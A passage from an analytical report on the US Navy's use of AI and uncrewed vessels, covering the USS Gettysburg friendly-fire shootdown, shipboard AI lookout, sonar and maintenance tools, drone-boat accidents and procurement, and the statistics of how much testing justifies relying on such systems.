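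The number of missiles intercepted is weaker evidence about how well crews avoid hitting friendly aircraft. A crew that fires at everything unidentified will stop more missiles but also hit more friendly aircraft, and an intercept count includes only the missiles. To judge the risk to friendly aircraft, we would need to know how often they appeared as unknown, including when the crew held fire. The Navy has not published that figure.

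The campaign also sped up software repairs. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a news story in the defence publication Janes, reports that Navy engineers and analysts worked with crews at sea to adjust radars and other Aegis equipment during the fighting. Officials described this work to him aboard ships in the Red Sea in June 2024, six months before the shootdown. After the shootdown, the Navy corrected the IFF software across the fleet and began 15 training initiatives.

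Waiting years for a scheduled update would have been dangerous when the attacks were already happening. But each changed version of the software has had less testing. An adjustment that helps the radar pick out small drones needs a check that friendly jets still appear correctly, and that check is easy to skip when incoming drones are the urgent problem. No public evidence shows that a wartime adjustment caused the fault on Gettysburg. But if Eyer is right that the Navy rushed the ship's software, the desire for speed contributed to both the accident and the repairs.

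The aircrews thought the repairs were too slow. Some of their accounts of the shootdown reached social media in early 2025, and investigators found that the crew involved was upset that "no action was being taken" to prevent another.

### How does this compare with 1988?

On both Vincennes and Gettysburg, a person decided to fire during combat, with little time. Vincennes's crew misread a correct picture in 1988, and a careful look at a console could have exposed the mistake. But Gettysburg's crew trusted a picture that was missing much of its information, so the same check might only have confirmed that the contact was unknown.

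IFF misled both crews, in opposite ways. The airliner seemed to give a military reply, while in 2024 genuine replies from friendly jets did not reach the right tracks. Both crews also started by presuming aircraft were hostile. On Gettysburg, that presumption came from an air-attack warning. Eyer says that under such a warning, ships are supposed to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule depends on friendly aircraft being able to identify themselves reliably, so it becomes dangerous when IFF and Link 16 are failing.

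As with USS Sides in 1988, someone on a nearby ship had a better idea of what the aircraft was. According to Eyer, at least one person on Truman said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

The two accidents call for different checks. Reading console data aloud might have saved the airliner but would have done little to protect the jets. Gettysburg's crew needed a warning on their displays that IFF was unreliable, and information from outside the ship. The carrier's flight deck crew knew which jets were still in the air, and one radio call could have corrected the belief that all of them had landed.

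## What AI is going aboard crewed warships?

USS Gettysburg's combat system worked largely from rules that people had written. By late 2026 the US Navy was also buying or trying out trained software to inspect ships, recognise vessels and listen for submarines, and it had plans for software that suggests which ship should fire. These systems advise people and leave the action to them, but a mistake by one could cost far more than a mistake by another:

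| Use | Example | Stage | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Hull inspection, radar repair assistant | Contract and pilot | A wasted or missed repair |
| Lookout | Intelligent Perception System | Production contract for five destroyers | A collision, or a wrong label in the combat information center |
| Sonar | SensorMAX | Trial on two helicopters | A missed submarine |
| Battle advice | Aids for the Integrated Combat System | Early development in 2023 | A missile fired at a friend, or not fired at an enemy |

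No independent test results appear to be public for any of them, and nobody appears to have proposed cutting crews because of them.

### Maintenance

Gecko Robotics inspects hulls, decks and welds with drones, wall-climbing robots and fixed sensors, and uses AI to help find structural problems. Its contract with the Navy began at $54 million for 18 ships. Six months later, in October 2026, the Navy raised the contract's value to as much as $300 million, according to *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M* (Simkins, 2026).

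The company claims savings of up to $8 million in repairs per ship. If the Navy spent the full $300 million, it would have to save that much on about 38 ships to break even. A missed crack could be serious, but cracks usually grow slowly enough for a later inspection to find them.

Another pilot project helps sailors repair the SPY radar, the main radar on Aegis ships. Commander Collin Fox of US Naval Surface Forces described it in *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (2026). The AI assistant runs on local computers and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer based on them. The answer can be wrong if the search finds a passage about a different version of the radar, or if the model adds a step that no passage supports.

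GAO's 2024 survey of executive officers showed that ships need the help. But the technicians who need the assistant most are the least experienced, so they are also the least able to spot a wrong answer. The assistant also can't supply information missing from the manuals, and such gaps contributed to the problems on USS Makin Island.

John Babick, a retired naval officer, sets out sensible conditions for such tools in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*. They should work without a satellite link, show their sources and uncertainty, and fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". He warns that a model trained on peacetime sailing may give bad maintenance advice in combat, when the crew pushes the machinery much harder. He also wants crews to keep practising without AI, because GPS eroded their skill at navigating by the stars. Babick works for the company EdgeRunner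 and has experience deploying AI at sea, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but he argues for helping sailors rather than replacing them.

### Cameras on five destroyers

On 22 October 2026 Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company that also supplies carmakers, announced a contract to put its Intelligent Perception System (IPS) on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Nearly everything public about IPS comes from the company. Its announcement gave no price, but *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites a report of $25 million, or about $5 million per ship. That price covers cameras, infrared sensors and computers as well as software. The names of the ships and the installation dates are not public.

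According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), IPS detects, classifies and tracks vessels as they move. The company has not published the details, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Cameras record visible light, and infrared sensors record heat, which can reveal a boat at night.
2. A trained model searches each image for vessels and gives each one a label, such as "tanker" or "fishing boat".
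3. Other software links the detections from one image to the next to form a track, and combines it with data from other sensors, such as radar.
4. The software projects the track forward and raises an alert if the vessel may come too close.

Watchstanders on the bridge see markings on the camera picture and information from the ship's navigation sensors, and they get alerts about vessels on potentially dangerous courses. People in the combat information center see the detected vessels, their types and their predicted movements.

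A common way to decide whether to raise an alert is to calculate how close two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. Let *x* and *y* be the other vessel's position to the side and ahead, and *u* and *v* its sideways and forward speed, all measured relative to the destroyer. Then:

closest distance = |*xv* − *yu*| ÷ √(*u*² + *v*²)

Suppose a tanker is 4 nautical miles straight ahead and the gap is closing at 16 knots. The software estimates that the tanker is also moving sideways at 2 knots, so it should pass about half a nautical mile away in 15 minutes. If that estimate is 2 knots too high, the ships will collide. Designers can allow for such errors by having the software warn about more vessels, but then more of the warnings will be false.

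IPS's false-alert rate therefore matters as much as the share of vessels it finds. If it tracked 100 vessels a day near a busy port and wrongly warned about three, it would raise about as many alerts as USS John S. McCain's crew had become used to clearing. Neither the Navy nor the company appears to have published IPS's false-alert rate or how many vessels it misses.

A wrong label could do more damage in the combat information center than on the bridge. The officer of the deck has to avoid a fishing boat even if IPS labels it a cargo ship, but if IPS labels it a warship, someone choosing targets may treat that as evidence, as happened with the F-14 label on USS Vincennes. IPS also produces digital records of the vessels it detects, which the Navy can use instead of handwritten logs and share across the fleet, so an uncorrected label could reach other ships.

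### From prototype to updates over the air

IPS grew out of a prototype called the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which Applied Intuition delivered in March 2026. DECK gathered thousands of hours of recordings from ships' sensors to train AI models. According to the company's announcement, DECK also detected and classified vessels in real time and showed the results to operators (Applied Intuition, 2026).

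Nexithon Technologies quotes Alex Campbell, the company's head of defence products, as saying that the company kept DECK separate from the ship's other systems to move quickly. That was a safe way to collect data, but it makes the prototype weak evidence of how IPS will work once engineers connect it to the ship. The 5,000 hours of recording are also hard to interpret, because eight cameras running day and night would record that much in 26 days, perhaps all in the same waters. It would be more useful to know how many different vessels the cameras recorded, and in what weather.

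The company intends to use IPS to keep adding to those recordings. The ship selects useful clips and sends them ashore when its satellite link and security rules allow. Developers there retrain the model and send back a new version, which the ship can install without returning to port.

The ship has to select clips because video uses so much bandwidth. If eight cameras each produced 5 megabits a second, a day's recording would take four days to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link, even with no other traffic. The selection could leave a gap in the training data, because software that chooses clips partly by what it has detected may never send the ones in which it missed a boat. Having sailors mark such misses, or sending some clips at random, would help.

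In DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026), Jason Brown, who runs Applied Intuition's defence business, compared DECK to data collection for driverless cars. He said continuous data gathering was why driverless cars were "a solved problem". The comparison is reasonable for fishing boats and ferries, which a destroyer meets all the time, but weaker for enemy warships, which are rarely recorded in peacetime and whose crews may try to disguise them.

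Quick updates could let engineers fix in weeks a fault that might otherwise wait for a ship's next refit, but tests of the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform. Salt, spray, exhaust and vibration also degrade cameras, so the same software may perform worse after six months at sea than on the day it was installed.

In its announcement, the company promised that DECK would reduce operators' workload but did not mention smaller crews. The Navy might still be tempted to count the cameras as lookouts, as it did in its plans for the DD(X). On the five destroyers, IPS would improve safety most if the lookouts stayed, because the lookouts and the system could catch each other's mistakes.

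### Listening for submarines

In July 2026 the US Navy tried out an AI sonar assistant, SensorMAX, with two MH-60R helicopters at the Rim of the Pacific exercise off Hawaii. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices with underwater microphones, and SensorMAX analysed the sound for signs of a submarine. A submarine's machinery tends to produce steady tones, and a model can be trained to pick them out from the noise of waves, animals and other ships.

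Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes SensorMAX, called the trial a success and reported that the aircrew could follow eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. SensorMAX helped the crew identify targets and did not attack anything itself. The Navy did not install it on a warship in this trial, though the company says the same software could work on ships.

The only published measure of SensorMAX's performance comes from an earlier trial against a standard training target. Richard Whitfield, a Lockheed Martin engineer quoted in Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, said the system cut the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes, compared with the five or so the company had expected. He said it also did better than expected at the exercise in Hawaii and was ready for real operations. Navy officials would not discuss immediate plans.

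Seven and a half minutes could matter a great deal in a submarine hunt, but the figure means little without a false-alarm rate, because software that labels more noises as submarines will also find a real one sooner. If SensorMAX judged the sound from each of eight sonobuoys once a minute, it would make 480 judgements an hour. Even if only 1 per cent were false alarms, the crew would have to check about five an hour. A missed submarine could sink a ship, but too many false alarms would use up sonobuoys and lead the crew to ignore later alarms.

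When SensorMAX detected an unfamiliar sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopters. This is useful against a submarine that nobody has recorded before. But if an operator mistakes a fishing boat for a submarine, the update could spread that mistake just as fast. Five minutes may be enough to check the update automatically against a library of old recordings, though not for another trial at sea. Lockheed Martin's announcement does not describe such an automatic check.

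The Navy is also using AI to hunt mines, and has awarded a contract worth nearly $100 million for software to train uncrewed underwater vehicles. The software lets the Navy monitor how well different detection models perform and correct them, according to ExecutiveBiz.

### Advice in battle

The Navy's most ambitious plan for crewed ships is the Integrated Combat System, common software that would let several ships fight as one. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) described it as still in the early stages. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then director of surface warfare, wanted it to include aids to help people decide quickly. The ships' combat systems would jointly select a course of action based on each ship's position, remaining weapons and other factors.

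Such advice depends on choices that a captain may not see on the screen. Suppose one destroyer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping an incoming missile but only four interceptors left, and another has an 80 per cent chance and 40 left. Software designed only to stop this missile would recommend the first ship. If it also allowed for another attack an hour later, it might recommend the second. Somebody has to decide in advance how much weight the software gives to saving interceptors for later attacks, and the captain needs to know what that weight is.

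Better advice about weapons can't correct a misidentified target. Given the bad data on the night Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, even a perfect decision aid might have recommended the best ship to fire at it. An officer with 20 seconds to decide has little time to question the recommendation, so a system that officially only advises could in practice make most of the decision.

Applied Intuition also wants a larger role on crewed ships. The company says it and the shipbuilder HII have agreed to explore extending software called Warship OS from uncrewed vessels to future crewed ones. On uncrewed vessels, the partners want the software to coordinate navigation, autonomy and mission systems, a much broader role than labeling camera images. For crewed ships, they have announced only early design work.

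### The July 2026 strategy

The Navy's leaders want all this to move faster. In July 2026, Acting Secretary of the Navy Hung Cao signed a seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which contains more than a dozen instructions and took effect immediately (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the strategy's central idea as a five-step cycle. The Navy first keeps sensor and weapons data that it would otherwise discard, then moves the data to where computers can process it and automates more of the security marking and access controls. Developers can then use the data.

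The destroyer contract follows the same pattern, and automatic security marking could remove one obstacle to sending its video ashore. The Navy wants automatic marking by the second quarter of fiscal 2027 (January to March 2027), according to MeriTalk. It also planned to begin putting generative AI aboard ships by the end of December 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*.

In August, Cao created a single office to develop and buy robotic and autonomous systems. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) describes this as a correction to years of fragmented buying. The office appears to be behind the IPS contract, which Applied Intuition announced 11 weeks later.

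The strategy also calls for a "wartime footing" on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by GovCIO Media. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether "alignment" means that an AI system does what its users intend or that different offices agree on a plan. If it means the first, the claim is easier to accept for a repair assistant whose answers a technician can check against the manual than for a label that may influence a decision to fire.

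## What happens when nobody is aboard to fix a failure?

When something breaks on an uncrewed vessel, a backup has to take over, someone has to correct the fault by radio, or the navy has to send people out. If none of these happens, the vessel drifts. In 2026 the US Navy used small uncrewed boats for a rescue and an attack, sent a larger uncrewed vessel out with a carrier group, and ordered 30 more vessels for long voyages. No published test shows that any of the ordered designs can run for a month at sea without repairs.

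### The jobs that remain

Optimal manning took about 50 sailors off each destroyer. An uncrewed surface vessel takes the same idea to zero, but most of the crew's work remains:

| Job | What replaces the sailor | How the replacement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Cameras, radar and trained software | Salt covers a lens, or the software misses a small boat |
| Avoiding collisions | Software that plans a course, or a remote operator | It misjudges what another ship will do |
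| Engine repair | Spare engines and pumps, remote restarts | One fault stops the spare as well |
| Damage control | Automatic pumps and extinguishers | A leak that a sailor could plug sinks the vessel |
| Decisions to use force | A person elsewhere, or rules written in advance | The link drops, or the rule doesn't fit the situation |

Some things are easier without a crew. An automatic system can fill a burning engine room with gas that would suffocate a sailor, and a commander can send the vessel where it would be wrong to send people.

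Engine repair is probably the hardest job to replace. An engine that breaks down on average once in 2,000 hours has about a 30 per cent chance of failing during a 30-day voyage. If a vessel has two such engines and can get home on one, its chance of being stranded by engine failure is about 9 per cent, provided the engines fail independently. But dirty fuel can stop both, much as a single zero stopped all of USS Yorktown's control terminals. Yorktown's crew recovered by typing in a different number. Engineers ashore could do that for an uncrewed vessel only if its radio and at least one of its computers still worked.

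"Drone boat" can mean a vessel that a person steers over a radio link or one whose own computers choose the course and speed needed to carry out an order, such as going to a certain point without hitting anything. A successful trip under remote control is good evidence about the hull and engines but little evidence about the software.

Many uncrewed vessels can be operated by remote control or run on their own software. Sea Hunter and Seahawk, built by Leidos, were the Navy's original prototypes for a medium-sized uncrewed vessel. A photograph in Plummer (2026), *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor operating Seahawk by local remote control in April. Around the time of that summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise, Sea Hunter covered more than 2,000 nautical miles between Pearl Harbor and San Diego under its own software, according to Ocean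 News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*. The voyage would be weaker evidence that the vessel can operate without a crew if an escort was close by or anyone went aboard to make repairs.

### Two accidents in 2025

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Jeans, who reported the collision for Reuters that August, also described an accident from a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel that suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

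A single anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. This suggests officials had doubts about the software, though L3Harris stood by its product.

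The collision involved at least two failures, since one boat stopped and the other didn't avoid it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat as approaching at high speed. A person at its controls would probably have pulled back the throttle. In the towing accident, a physical switch that cuts off the engine, like the key that keeps power from the launchers on an Aegis ship, would be a simple way to protect the people nearby whatever the software did.

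No later accident of this kind appears to be public. That is only weak evidence that the boats have improved, because the public learned of the collision only when Reuters obtained the videos.

### A rescue, an attack and a carrier group

By March 2026, about eight months after the collision, BlackSea's boats were patrolling in the war with Iran, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The Navy does not appear to have published what it or the builders changed in between.

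In June an Army Apache helicopter crashed off Oman, and a Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by Saronic, recovered the helicopter's two crew members. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the boat had been in the region since March. It was therefore still working after about three months there, presumably with people maintaining it between trips. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) describes the boat as "Navy-operated", so it is unclear how much of the rescue its software handled.

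On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) calls this the first American use of sea drones in combat. The strike was easier than a patrol in some ways, because the target didn't move and the boats didn't have to come back.

The deployment with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt is closer to what the Navy wants from larger vessels. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced in October that the carrier's strike group was the first to take a medium-sized uncrewed vessel with it. "Imagine having more guns out there," he said (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but it is almost certainly Seahawk, which trained with the group in April.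 Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* had identified Seahawk as the vessel before the group left.

A carrier group has mechanics, spare parts and helicopters, so it is a fairly safe place to find out what breaks. If Seahawk completes the deployment, the Navy will learn a lot about how an uncrewed vessel works alongside crewed ships, but less about how one works alone, unless it also publishes how often people had to go aboard.

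### From prototypes to an order for 30

The Navy has changed its plans for larger vessels twice since mid-2025. It first merged its separate programs for medium and large vessels into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. According to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict*, it cancelled that program in March 2026, about eight months after introducing it and on the same day the Pentagon confirmed the patrols by BlackSea's boats.

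Its replacement is a "marketplace" in which companies build vessels largely at their own risk, and companies that complete sea trials can receive production orders without another competition. Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of surface warfare, explained the change to a Senate subcommittee in April. Their statement, Gassler and Trinque (2026), *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, says that industry's technology is mature enough to go straight to production without more government-funded prototypes.

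On 29 May, the U.S. Navy chose seven companies for the trials (U.S. Navy, 2026). Four months later it ordered ten vessels each from Saronic, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Galliano Marine Services, at an average of $40 million per vessel, or about $1.2 billion in all. The first are due before the end of September 2027 (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*).

Saronic has given the most detail about its trial. Its 180-foot Marauder completed more than 140 scenarios in eight days of continuous running "without failure". In some, the vessel had to find and follow other ships without radar. The trial is useful evidence about keeping a lookout and avoiding collisions, but eight days is a less convincing test of the machinery. The Navy does not appear to have published its own results.

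The Navy asked for vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare*. That trip takes just over four days. The article points out that such a voyage demonstrates endurance but doesn't show how commanders could use the vessel when communications are poor.

All seven companies completed the first phase of the trials, so either all seven designs were good or the trials were too easy to separate the good ones from the rest. Leidos was among the four companies that won no order, although its Sea Hunter and Seahawk have spent years at sea. The Navy's experience with those two vessels is therefore weaker evidence about the 30 it has bought, which come from other builders. Similarly, after Yorktown tried out one company's machinery controls under Smart Ship, the Navy ordered another company's for the other cruisers.

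### Thirty days without a mechanic

Congress's 2021 defence act required the Navy to run engine systems for 720 hours (30 days) before it began developing large uncrewed vessels. Nobody could repair, maintain or adjust the equipment during the run. Six teams had succeeded by the end of 2024, according to *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), an announcement from NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command.

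The last of these tests took place on land, at a Daimler Trucks site in Utah, so the engine wasn't exposed to rolling waves, dirt stirred up in its fuel tank or seaweed in its cooling pipes. Testing lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, although one unbroken run needs only 30. The extra time may have gone on preparation, or earlier runs may have failed. If they did, the engine is less reliable than one that lasts 30 days at the first attempt.

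The 30-day requirement seems to still apply, but at a different stage. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) reports that, under the text House and Senate negotiators agreed for the 2026 defence act, any construction contract for a medium or large uncrewed vessel must require a 720-hour demonstration without repairs, and the Navy can't accept delivery until the demonstration succeeds. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Seapower reported that an earlier Senate version had also changed the rules for these demonstrations so that more companies could take part.

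The old rule kept the Navy from starting development until it had a reliable engine. The new rule lets it sign a contract first and find out before delivery whether the engine is reliable. This is faster, and it may produce better evidence if the builder tests the systems it will deliver. But if the first vessel breaks down on day 12, others of the same design may already be half built.

It is less clear whether the rule covers the 30 vessels ordered in September. Saronic's award is an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from many of the usual rules for government contracts. But the rule also restricts the spending of procurement money, so it may apply anyway. If it does, Marauder's eight days are about a quarter of the required time. The Navy does not appear to have announced a 30-day demonstration for the vessels.

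The same act also required the Navy to certify that the first batch of Modular Attack Surface Craft was "purpose-built unmanned", with no living space or other support for people. Such space adds cost and weight. It also makes room for a crew during trials, whose quiet repairs can hide unreliable machinery. But the clause named a program that the Navy cancelled three months later, so it may not bind the replacement.

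### Was the Navy too slow?

GAO thought the Navy was moving too slowly. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the public version of a classified March 2025 report, for which auditors interviewed more than 200 officials. They found that the Navy had worked on such systems for decades but had turned few of them into regular programs. Its leaders and their priorities kept changing. Uncrewed vessels had to compete with traditional ships for money, and sensors or software that could serve boats, submarines and aircraft did not clearly belong in any one part of the budget.

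GAO also criticised the Navy for fixing the requirements for its large uncrewed vessels too early. It recommended that the Navy follow leading companies, which build an early version, try it with users and revise the requirements to match what it can do. This is an argument for speed, but it depends on measuring the results. In a follow-up to an earlier report, GAO noted that as of September 2024 the Navy still had no measures of how well its uncrewed systems performed as a group. GAO had also recommended criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready to become a program.

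The marketplace follows the first half of GAO's advice well. The order will come close to following the second half too if the Navy runs the first few vessels hard, records each breakdown and changes the design. If the builders deliver all 30 before those lessons arrive, every vessel may have the same fault.

The Navy agreed with GAO. In late 2025 it put about 200 projects from 25 offices under Gassler, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. It changed how it buys robotic systems again in August 2026, and in October Cao announced that Christopher Miller would run the buying. The new structure is what GAO wanted, but the turnover in leadership looks rather like what GAO had complained about.

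Some of the Navy's leaders see that buying vessels is not enough. "A prototype is not combat power," wrote Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, when the Navy opened a centre in September to train sailors and develop robotic systems. He added that a trained sailor also needs a reliable system, maintenance, software and tactics (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*). The order for 30 vessels came five days after the centre opened.

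### Why Ukraine can use less reliable boats

Ukraine has had the most success with drone boats, though it hasn't solved the problem of keeping them running reliably for a month. Its boats are mostly remote-controlled, look like speedboats without seats and cost close to $250,000 each, according to Jeans. Many carry explosives and make only one trip. *The first USV duel* (2026) describes how they have forced Russia to move its most valuable Black Sea warships east to Novorossiysk.

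Ukraine does not appear to have published how often the boats break down, but a simple calculation shows why it can tolerate a lot of failures. Suppose that a boat breaks down on average once every 200 hours, and compare a short attack with a Pacific crossing:

| | Attack near home | Pacific crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 300 nautical miles | 5,000 nautical miles |
| Time at 25 knots | 12 hours | 200 hours |
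| Chance of no breakdown | 94% | 37% |
| Price of the vessel | $250,000 | $40 million |

If Ukraine sends ten such boats, it can expect about nine to finish the trip without breaking down, and each one that fails costs it $250,000. It could buy 160 of them for the price of one of the US Navy's new vessels. To have the same 94 per cent chance of crossing the Pacific, a vessel would have to run about 17 times as long between breakdowns. Showing that it can takes many more hours of trials.

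A vessel that breaks down on a crossing wouldn't necessarily be lost, since a second engine might bring it home or a ship might tow it. But help could be days away, and an enemy might arrive first and take the vessel along with its software and weapons. Uncrewed systems may have proved themselves in Ukraine, Caudle said in October, but "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, as quoted in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*.

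The American attack on Bandar Abbas resembled Ukraine's attacks much more than a Pacific patrol, and unreliable boats would be acceptable for more attacks like it. But Jeans reported that the US Navy's autonomous speedboats could cost as much as a few million dollars each, so the Navy can't waste them as freely as Ukraine can. A low price also doesn't excuse faults that endanger people nearby, as the accident with the support boat showed.

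Ukraine may also need more reliable drone boats as it gives them other work. On 12 September 2026 its navy announced that one had used a machine gun to sink a Russian drone boat, apparently the first fight of its kind. A boat with a gun can come back and fight again, so a breakdown on the way home is a greater loss than it would be for a boat built to explode.

### If the controlling ship is lost

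Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships would keep command of uncrewed ones even in the hardest combat conditions. Shephard's article raises the question of what happens if the controlling ship is lost. The link can also break while that ship is still afloat, if the enemy jams the radio or the ship stops transmitting to avoid giving away its position.

Designers have to decide in advance what the uncrewed vessel will do then, and each choice has a drawback:

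- **Stop and wait:** The vessel can't carry out an outdated order, but it is easy to capture and may drift into traffic.
- **Go to a meeting point:** The crew may recover it later, but it leaves a gap in the group and may have to navigate without GPS.
- **Continue with the last order:** It stays useful, but friendly ships may have moved into its path since then.
- **Take orders from another ship:** A person remains in charge, but both ships have to know which of them has control.

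Handing control to another ship looks best when one is available, but USS John S. McCain's crew lost track of which console had the steering even though all the consoles were on one ship. The same confusion could arise more easily between two ships with a poor radio link. A handover would need confirmation from both sides and a rule for what happens if only one side's message gets through.

Weapons make the choice harder. If the vessel holds its fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. If its software may keep firing under rules approved earlier, nobody can correct it when the situation changes. When USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, someone could at least radio its crew to stop.

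In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee passed a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require the Navy to certify that its drone boats work when communications fail and when GPS or other positioning is unavailable, according to Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026). It would also push the Navy to buy commercial boats more quickly. The certification would be most useful if testers cut the link without warning, in traffic and partway through a handover, then left the vessel alone long enough to see what it did.

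## How much testing would justify relying on shipboard AI?

To show that an AI lookout makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 contacts (vessels it has to detect and label), testers need about 30,000 contacts in a row without a mistake. To show that an uncrewed vessel can complete nine out of ten 90-day voyages, they need more than five years of running time. Both figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the software. Simulation, backups and human checks can reduce the number of trials, but each needs its own evidence.

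### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a mistake in one trial out of 100 on average. Its chance of completing 300 independent trials without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5 per cent. So after 300 trials without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, because a system with that error rate or a higher one would pass less than one time in 20.

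In general, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean trials, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The required limit on the error rate depends on the job. Three hundred correct answers might be enough for a radar repair assistant. For a lookout, even a limit of 1 error in 10,000 is not very strict. At that rate, five destroyers that each met 100 vessels a day would together average one mistake every 20 days. They would need 60 days to collect the 30,000 error-free contacts.

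A single mistake during the trial raises the requirement to about 47,000 contacts. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 contacts.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the formula for any level of confidence. They wanted to test software that estimates shop customers' ages, but the arithmetic is the same for ships:

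clean trials needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

By the formula Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use, 22 voyages without a failure would give 90 per cent confidence that a vessel completes at least nine voyages in ten. At 90 days each, that is 1,980 vessel-days. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also cite an argument that 14 runs may be enough. By their formula, 14 runs without a failure give only 77 per cent confidence, so the remaining confidence would have to come from other knowledge about the design.

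The trials of the US Navy's new uncrewed vessels were much shorter than this. The eight-day trial of Saronic's Marauder, with more than 140 clean scenarios, puts the upper limit on the chance of failure at about 2 per cent per scenario. Even the 30-day run that Congress has required is weak evidence about a 90-day voyage. A vessel that broke down every ten days on average would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Many short runs cannot fully replace long ones either. Sixty-six voyages of 30 days also add up to 1,980 vessel-days, but they could miss a fault that appears only on day 70.

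### Repeated scenes and rare weather

The formula treats every trial as a fresh, random draw from the conditions of real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper on the statistics of software testing, explicitly requires each kind of test case to come up as often as it will in service. USS Yorktown's favourable assessment covered months at sea, but apparently no case of a sailor entering a zero in the wrong field.

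Large collections of test data can contain few independent trials. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can inflate the scores of software that classifies ships by their sound. They used two public collections of recordings from underwater microphones off western Canada. When clips of the same ship could appear in both the training and the test data, the software was right 69 to 71 per cent of the time on one collection and 82 to 89 per cent on the other. The software had partly learned to recognise individual ships, so when each ship appeared in only the training data or only the test data, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent on the first collection and 35 to 42 per cent on the second.

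The second collection has about 13 hours of ship noise, cut into about 47,000 one-second clips, but the clips come from only 93 ships. For software that classified every clip correctly, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1 in 16,000 if each clip counted as a trial, but only below about 1 in 31 if each ship did. The second figure is safer for a navy that expects to meet new ships. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound improved it by about 1 point.

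Cameras have the same problem, because one video frame looks much like the next. A detector of floating rubbish in rivers scored 0.672 out of 1 when its developers split the frames at random, and 0.261 when they kept similar frames together, according to *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025). The ship-detection dataset in *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has 100,576 images, but they come from three months of voyages. Its developers labelled every vessel "ship", because the type matters little for avoiding collisions. A perfect score on these images would therefore be no evidence that software can tell a warship from a tanker.

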